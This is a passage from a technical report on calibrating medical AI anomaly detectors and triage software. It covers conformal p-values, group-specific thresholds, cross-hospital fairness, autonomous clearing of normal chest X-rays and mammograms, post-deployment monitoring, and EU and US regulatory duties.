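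p = (1 + number of healthy calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

Here n is the number of people in the calibration set. If n is 99 and two of those people score at least as high as the new person, p is 3/100. A detector that flags everyone with a p of 0.05 or less will flag a healthy person at most 5% of the time.

The guarantee follows from counting places in a ranking. If the new person is healthy and comes from the same population as the calibration set, their score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so it has a 5% chance of being among the top five. The argument works for any detector and any distribution of scores, but it assumes that the healthy people are *exchangeable*, meaning that the new person's score is no more likely to be high than anyone else's. Calibrating on volunteers and then testing patients breaks this assumption, as does changing scanners.

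Inverse-probability weights can repair some of these mismatches. The builder adds up the weights of the calibration scores instead of counting the scores, and replaces the 1 in the formula with the new person's weight. If the 75 healthy people from the lung-scar archive formed the calibration set for a screening programme, the smallest possible p for someone without the scar would rise from 1/76 (1.3%) to 20/1,020 (2.0%). The correction makes the false-alarm rate right for the new population, but it also makes strong evidence harder to obtain.

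Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, warn that the false-alarm guarantee holds only on average over the calibration sets a hospital might have drawn. With 99 people in the calibration set and a 5% target, about nine hospitals in ten would get a true false-alarm rate between 2% and 9%. With 999 people, the range would be about 4% to 6%. They also offer a stricter version that holds for a chosen share of hospitals, such as 90%, but it can detect less illness.

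### Separate thresholds for each group

The guarantee also holds only on average across people. If 95% of the calibration set comes from group A, a detector can flag 5% of healthy people overall and still flag healthy people in group B at more than twice the rate of those in group A. The obvious remedy is to calibrate each group separately, so that a person from group B is compared only with healthy members of group B.

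This corrects the false alarms but can make the misses worse. The table shows how each correction affects group B in the two-group example, where illness shifts everyone's value by 20.

| Correction | Healthy people flagged | Ill people flagged, if illness lowers the value | Ill people flagged, if illness raises the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 23% | 78% |
| Equal shares in training | 5% | 30% | 61% |
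| Own threshold, shared baseline | 5% | 12% | 64% |
| Own baseline | 5% | 52% | 52% |

With a separate threshold for group B, the detector still measures distance from the shared average of 100.4, although the group's healthy values centre on 108. To avoid flagging healthy people with high values, the threshold has to widen equally on both sides of that average. Group B's limits become 76.3 and 124.5, and the detector misses most people whose illness lowers their value because they fall between those limits. Only a baseline centred on group B, such as one that takes the group as an input, solves both the false alarms and the missed cases.

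Separate thresholds also depend on correctly labeled calibration records. Suppose radiologists overlooked disease in five of the 99 "healthy" X-rays from one group, and those five have the highest scores. To be flagged at the 5% level, a new patient from that group would then have to score higher than at least one of the overlooked cases, not just higher than all 94 truly healthy people.

### Groups with too few healthy records

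The smallest p that the formula can give is 1/(n + 1). For a group with 40 healthy calibration records, that is 1/41, or about 2.4%. A detector that flags people at the 1% level can therefore never flag anyone from that group, however ill they are. Its false-alarm rate for the group would be zero, which would look perfect. Flagging at the 1% level requires at least 99 healthy people from the group, and the 5% level requires at least 19. UK Biobank's average scanning rate suggests that it scanned about 23 Bangladeshi participants. That would be enough for the 5% level but not the 1% level, and only if the builder used none of them for training.

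The limit is more severe when a clinic tests many people together and wants to control the share of its alarms that are false. If it tests m people and will accept a share α, the usual procedure finds the largest number k for which the kth smallest p-value is at most αk/m, then flags the k people with the smallest p-values. Hennhöfer and Preisach consider 1,000 people tested against 1,000 calibration records, with α at 10%. The procedure then flags nobody unless at least ten people have very small p-values. If only five of the 1,000 are ill, even a perfect detector will find about 3% of them on average. With 40 calibration records, the procedure would flag either nobody or at least 244 people.

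One compromise is to move a small group's threshold part of the way towards the shared one. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) describes this for models that predict survey answers:

group's threshold = w · (threshold from the group's own records) + (1 − w) · (shared threshold)

The weight w is close to 1 for large groups and close to 0 for small ones. If w were 0.5 for group B, the detector would flag 7.6% of its healthy members, roughly midway between the 5% and 11.2% in the table. The threshold becomes more stable, but the group loses its guarantee. Small groups, which started with the highest false alarm rates, benefit the least.

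### Unknown and overlapping groups

A hospital that has not recorded a patient's group can't tell which threshold to use. A cautious solution is to calculate p for every group the patient might belong to and keep the largest. This keeps the false-alarm rate within its limit whichever group is correct, but the hospital will miss more illness, particularly if one of the possible groups has only 40 calibration records. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) instead allows partial membership, so a patient could count as 70% likely to belong to one group and 30% to another.

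These methods don't protect a group that nobody has thought of. *Efficient Federated Conformal Prediction with Group-Conditional Guarantee* (2026) states that its guarantee covers only groups named in advance, and that finding others is a separate task. If an audit finds one, the builder can add it to the list and calibrate for it with new healthy records.

*Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) explains that separate calibration is exact only if no one belongs to two groups, but a woman of 80 belongs to both women and people over 75. Dividing people by both sex and age removes the overlap but leaves fewer records in each group. Keeping the larger of the woman's two p-values limits false alarms among women as a whole and people over 75 as a whole, but not among older women in particular. If half of the people over 75 are women, the detector could flag 10% of healthy older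 women and no healthy older men and still meet its 5% limit for that age group.

Newer methods fit thresholds for many overlapping groups at once, but they are still limited by the shortage of records. For one such method, *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives a guarantee whose margin of error is inversely proportional to the group's share of the population, so the margin is ten times as wide for a group that makes up 2% as for one that makes up 20%.

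### Corrections that did not carry over

A correction that works at one hospital may not work at the next. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 chest X-ray classifiers on MIMIC-CXR, the Boston archive. They compared ordinary training with five alternatives, including rebalancing, extra weight for badly served groups, and two methods that hide group information the same way as Zhang and Davidson's.

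In Boston, ordinary classifiers for an enlarged heart had miss rates that differed by about 20 percentage points between people aged 18 to 40 and people over 80. Several of the corrected classifiers closed this gap while keeping a similar AUROC. For the label "no finding", however, fairer classifiers had less accurate probabilities and lower average precision.

Yang and colleagues then tested the classifiers on five archives from outside Boston. Classifiers that were more accurate in Boston were generally more accurate elsewhere, but those that were fairer in Boston were not consistently fairer elsewhere. For fluid around the lungs, the correlation between the age gap in Boston and the age gap elsewhere was 0.98. For a collapsed lung, with patients grouped by sex and race, it was −0.50, so the classifiers that were fairest in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was negative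 in five of the 16 combinations of finding and patient characteristic, and weak in three more.

For example, a classifier trained at Stanford to predict "no finding" missed disease about equally often in men and women there. In Boston, its rate of missed disease rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 points for women, which opened a gap of about 3 points. The classifier itself had not changed, but the new X-rays were harder for it to classify correctly in women.

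Yang and colleagues found smaller gaps outside Boston, on average, when they chose the classifiers that encoded the least group information than when they chose those with the smallest gap in Boston. One of the methods that hide group information also transferred best. The reported p-values are very small, but they appear to come from resampling 42 test settings 1,000 times, so they overstate the certainty of the result. The study tested classifiers, and hiding group information might work differently in an anomaly detector.

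Later evidence also gives little reason to rely on rebalancing alone. In the 2026 study by Lotfinia and colleagues, starting with racially balanced X-rays did not change the overall pattern of racial gaps in false alarms. A builder who moves a corrected detector to another hospital therefore needs records of healthy local patients from each group to reset the thresholds and check whether the correction still works.

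### Matching the correction to the cause

The right choice depends on why a group's scores are wrong, and some causes call for new records or labels instead of a calculation.

| Cause of the error | Suitable correction | Main condition or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy people entered the archive at different rates | Inverse-probability weights | Someone must know or estimate the chance of entry, and it can't be zero |
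| Some healthy people never entered | New records from those people | No weight or threshold can replace them |
| A group has enough varied records but a small share of the archive | Rebalancing | Equal shares may still leave unequal results |
| A group's healthy values centre on a different point | A baseline that takes the group as an input | The difference must be harmless |
| Healthy scores run high in one group, but illness still raises them further | A separate threshold for the group | At least 99 clean calibration records to flag at the 1% level |
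| Scores reflect a scanner or another feature unrelated to illness | Training that hides the feature | It may also hide signs of disease |
| The archive files illness as normal more often in one group | Expert relabelling | Extra weight or a separate threshold could hide more illness |

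## Using the baseline in practice and keeping it valid

The harm an error does depends on how the hospital uses the model's output. If a radiologist reads every X-ray anyway, a wrongly cleared patient only waits longer. If nobody reads the X-rays the model labels normal, an illness may go unnoticed until the patient comes back. Trials of this use have mostly tested classifiers trained to recognise named findings, but an anomaly detector would have to pass the same tests.

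### Leaving normal chest X-rays unread

In *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues studied how many chest X-rays a hospital could safely leave unread. In this Danish study, described earlier, radiologists used a list of harmless findings to sort 1,961 X-rays into 1,231 remarkable (62.8%) and 730 unremarkable ones. The researchers measured the program's specificity (the share of unremarkable X-rays it clears) at three levels of sensitivity (the share of remarkable X-rays it flags). The last two columns below are calculated from their figures.

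| Sensitivity | Specificity | Unremarkable X-rays cleared | Remarkable X-rays cleared (expected) | Share of cleared X-rays that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 24.5% | 179 | 1.2 | 0.7% |
| 99.0% | 47.1% | 344 | 12.3 | 3.5% |
| 98.0% | 52.7% | 385 | 24.6 | 6.0% |

Lowering the sensitivity from 99.0% to 98.0% clears another 41 unremarkable X-rays but also about 12 additional remarkable ones, which is a poor exchange. The 99.9% sensitivity is based on roughly one missed X-ray, so the true miss rate could be as high as 0.45%. The researchers also found these thresholds on the same X-rays they used to measure specificity, so a hospital that copies one may not get the same sensitivity.

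RSNA describes some of these critical findings. At all three thresholds, the program missed a faint rib fracture in a 49-year-old woman, which the original report had also missed. At 98.0%, it also missed the misplaced catheter mentioned earlier and a 67-year-old woman's tumour, which resembled a harmless thickening of the lung's lining. The radiologist had reported the tumour and sent her for a CT scan. In a 30-year-old woman, the program flagged enlarged lymph nodes that the report had missed.

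The original reports flagged only 87.2% of the remarkable X-rays. When Plesner and colleagues set the program to the same sensitivity, it missed as many X-rays as the reports did, but 27 of its misses were critical, compared with 14 of theirs. Plesner suggests that radiologists do better on serious findings because they consider the patient's situation. The program had no more critical misses than the reports once its sensitivity reached 95.4%. A hospital should therefore not accept a program for unread X-rays just because its overall sensitivity matches a radiologist's.

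### A year of silent running

In a silent trial, a program scores patients' images as they arrive, but nobody uses the scores in the patients' care. Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, ran a later version of the same product this way for 12 months at five British hospital sites. It cleared 12,422 of 63,083 X-rays, or 20%, with a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 35%. These figures look worse than the Danish results, but the British trial used software to label the radiologists' reports as normal or abnormal, whereas Danish radiologists had labelled the X-rays themselves.

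The program and the labels disagreed on about 750 of the cleared X-rays. Expert review attributed 412 of these to errors by the labelling software and found 31 clinically significant misses by the program, mostly subtle lesions or lesions that overlapped other structures.

Storey and colleagues report significant misses in 0.05% of all X-rays. Among cleared X-rays the rate is 0.25%, or one in 400, which is the relevant figure for a patient whose X-ray nobody will read. Even this is probably too low, because the experts reviewed only disagreements, and a case counted as an agreement if the radiologist had also missed the lesion. In the Danish study, the reports missed 12.8% of remarkable X-rays, so such shared misses could be fairly common.

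### How the referral mix changes the risk

The share of cleared X-rays that are wrong depends on who comes for an X-ray. If π is the share of patients with findings, then

share wrong = π · (1 − sensitivity) / (π · (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − π) · specificity)

The table applies the Danish figures at 99.0% sensitivity to 1,000 patients at each of two clinics.

| | 62.8% have findings | 20% have findings |
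|---|---|---|
| Patients with findings, cleared | 6.3 | 2 |
| Patients without findings, cleared | 175 | 377 |
| Share of cleared X-rays that are wrong | 3.5% | 0.5% |

When the software clears an X-ray, it is almost seven times as likely to be wrong in the clinic with more findings. This supports RSNA's suggestion that such software may do especially well with outpatients, most of whom have normal X-rays.

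But the 0.5% figure is correct only if sensitivity stays at 99.0%, and it may fall in a clinic with healthier patients because their findings tend to be subtler. Suppose the program flags 99.8% of obvious findings and 95% of subtle ones. If one finding in six is subtle, its sensitivity is 99.0%. If half are subtle, its sensitivity is 97.4%, and it would be wrong about 1.4% of the X-rays it clears in the clinic with fewer findings.

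Hospital patients also tend to have several findings at once. The Danish program scored each X-ray by its highest value for any finding, so every extra finding gave it another chance to flag the patient. If it recognised each of three findings 80% of the time, independently, it would flag 99.2% of patients who had all three but only 80% of those with one.

### A certificate for unread mammograms

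Few women who attend breast screening have cancer. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study of 30,724 screening examinations in which sending only high-risk scans to radiologists would have cut their reading by about 70%. It would also have missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. If 60 in 10,000 women had such a cancer, one or two of them would be missed. The researchers calculated the 2.7% from past scans and did not include cancers that appeared between screenings.

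Vara (2026), a Berlin company, announced on 2 September that its software had received European certification to report clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist. At least one radiologist must still read every other mammogram. The certification is for Class IIb under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a class that MedTech Dive describes as medium to high risk. It covers organised screening only, and each country's guidelines determine whether a programme may use the software this way.

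*Vara receives world-first CE certification for autonomous AI in breast cancer screening* (2026), a Vara press release republished by its investor VI Partners, calls the PRAIM study "an important evidence base" for the certificate and also cites seven years of monitoring the software in use. PRAIM included 463,094 women at 12 German sites. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when they used the software and 5.7 when they did not.

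The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that PRAIM tested software that supported radiologists rather than replaced them. The radiologists also chose when to use it, so the two groups of women may have differed in other ways. PRAIM is good evidence that the software can help radiologists find cancer, but its detection rates cannot show how many cancers would be missed in mammograms that no radiologist reads. Neither the press release nor the company's longer post gives that number. The independent organisation that assessed the software for the certificate may have seen more evidence, but Vara has not named it.

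### Testing at the hospital first

A certificate or a foreign trial can't reliably show how a program will work on a hospital's own patients, so the hospital can start with an acceptance test on recent local X-rays. Two radiologists label the X-rays without seeing the program's output, because the original reports miss too much to serve as the standard.

To be 95% confident that the program clears fewer than 1% of patients with findings, the hospital needs about 300 X-rays with findings if the program misses none, about 475 if it misses one, or about 630 if it misses two. If 20% of patients have findings, collecting 300 such X-rays takes about 1,500 patients, and the hospital needs that many from each group it wants to check separately. Until a small group has enough, radiologists can keep reading all of its X-rays.

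The next step is silent running, which can expose faults that a test on selected images would miss, such as a scanner that sends images with light and dark reversed. Running the model silently for a full year also covers the winter, when chest infections change the mix of patients. The hospital should fix the threshold before this stage, then compare false alarms and misses by age, sex, ethnicity, scanner and referring department.

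### Monitoring and recalibration

The hospital can monitor the share of X-rays that the program flags in each group without waiting for diagnoses, which makes it the quickest signal. If a scanner produces 400 X-rays a week and the program normally flags 80% of them, chance alone will rarely move a week's figure outside 74–86%. For a group with 25 X-rays a week, the range would be 56–100%, which is too wide to be useful, so the hospital would have to combine about 16 weeks of X-rays to get the 74–86% range.

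An unusual flag rate shows that something has changed but doesn't identify the cause. If flags rise because of a flu outbreak, moving the threshold to restore the old rate would hide illness. If they rise because a new scanner produces noisier images, recalibration is the right response. A steady rate doesn't prove that the model is still safe to use, because a scanner that makes healthy people look more abnormal can also make some diseases harder to see, and the extra false alarms can offset the missed cases.

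Vara describes a monitoring system called ATMON that tracks equipment changes, daily performance signals, cancer detection and the share of women recalled for more tests. When a signal goes outside its limits, the site returns to full reading by radiologists. The design is sensible, but the company's post does not give the limits, and a drop in cancer detection takes a long time to notice. A site that screens 2,000 women a month might find 12 cancers, give or take three or four by chance, so a drop of a fifth would not stand out in one month.

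A hospital can write its own triggers down before it stops reading cleared X-rays:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| New scanner, software version or referral rule | Radiologists read all affected X-rays while the hospital repeats the acceptance test |
| Flag rate in one group outside its limits | Radiologists read all of that group's X-rays until someone finds the cause |
| Too many errors in a random sample of cleared X-rays | Full reading everywhere, then recalibration on newly labelled local X-rays |
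| One critical miss | A search for similar cleared X-rays, and full reading of that type if there are more misses |

### When cleared records become training data

A hospital that retrains an anomaly detector needs new normal records, and the easiest to get are the ones the detector has already cleared. Hill warns that software that keeps learning in use needs safeguards so that it doesn't "get better at generating incorrect output".

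The earlier example of one measurement in two healthy groups shows how this can happen even if nobody is ill. Suppose new healthy people arrive each year, 95% from group A and 5% from group B. The hospital trains the next model only on the people the current model cleared, and again sets the limits at 1.96 standard deviations from the mean.

| | Healthy people flagged, group A | Healthy people flagged, group B |
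|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.7% | 11.2% |
| After one retraining | 8.3% | 17.3% |
| After two | 10.9% | 20.9% |
| After three | 12.6% | 23.3% |

Each model removes unusual healthy people from the next training set, so the limits keep narrowing. Sick people whom the model clears stay in the set. At the Danish hospitals, 3.5% of the X-rays cleared at 99.0% sensitivity would show findings. That is about the level of contamination that harmed the autoencoder in Behrendt and colleagues' experiment, although the tumours there may have been easier to see. If the hospital also tests the new model on cleared X-rays labelled "normal", every repeated miss will count as a correct answer.

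Random human review breaks the loop. Before the program scores anything, the hospital randomly selects a share of all X-rays, for example 5%, for a radiologist to read regardless of score. The radiologist should see them mixed with other X-rays and not know which ones the program cleared. Because the program doesn't affect which X-rays are selected, the hospital can use the sample to measure misses and to train the next baseline.

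If the sample is small, a hospital can add the flagged X-rays that radiologists have read and found normal, but it then needs to weight the cleared ones. In the clinic where 20% of patients have findings, the program flags 423 of every 800 healthy people and clears 377. Radiologists would read all 423 but only 5% of the 377, or about 19. Without weights, flagged X-rays would make up 96% of the new normal archive instead of the true 53%. Giving each of the 19 a weight of 20 brings the share back to about 53%. A hospital can also sample more heavily from a rarely recorded group, for example 20% instead of 5%, and give its cleared X-rays a weight of 5.

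Random review finds only abnormalities that radiologists can see. The hospital can catch some of the others by checking whether patients with cleared X-rays received a serious diagnosis in the following year.

### Legal duties in Europe and the United States

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires the data used to train and test a high-risk system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also suit the groups and setting in which the system will be used. Providers must look for harmful biases, especially where outputs influence future inputs, as in the retraining loop. The article doesn't set a minimum number of people per group or require a separate error rate for each. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to give performance for specific groups, but only "when appropriate".

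These duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses, such as some decisions about welfare benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including many medical devices. Simple devices certified by their own manufacturers do not count as high-risk, according to RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*. Systems on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Software certified in 2026 could therefore remain exempt from Article 10 for years.

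The duties may never fully apply to medical devices. The law firm Hogan Lovells explains that very few provisions of the AI Act would still cover them under a Commission proposal of December 2025. According to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, the committee largely kept the proposed reform of device law. TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warns that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients.

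Since July 2026, the amended Act has helped auditors by allowing hospitals and other users, as well as providers, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data would not be enough, may not share the sensitive data with other parties, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias or its retention period ends. The deletion rule could make it harder to monitor the same groups year after year.

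In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies more on guidance. Hill lists ten principles that the FDA published with the British and Canadian regulators in 2021. They include using datasets that represent the intended patients, keeping test data independent of the training data, monitoring models after release and controlling the risks of retraining. Hill notes that it isn't always clear how a developer can show compliance. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance is more specific and recommends reporting performance separately by characteristics such as age, sex, race, clinical site and imaging equipment.
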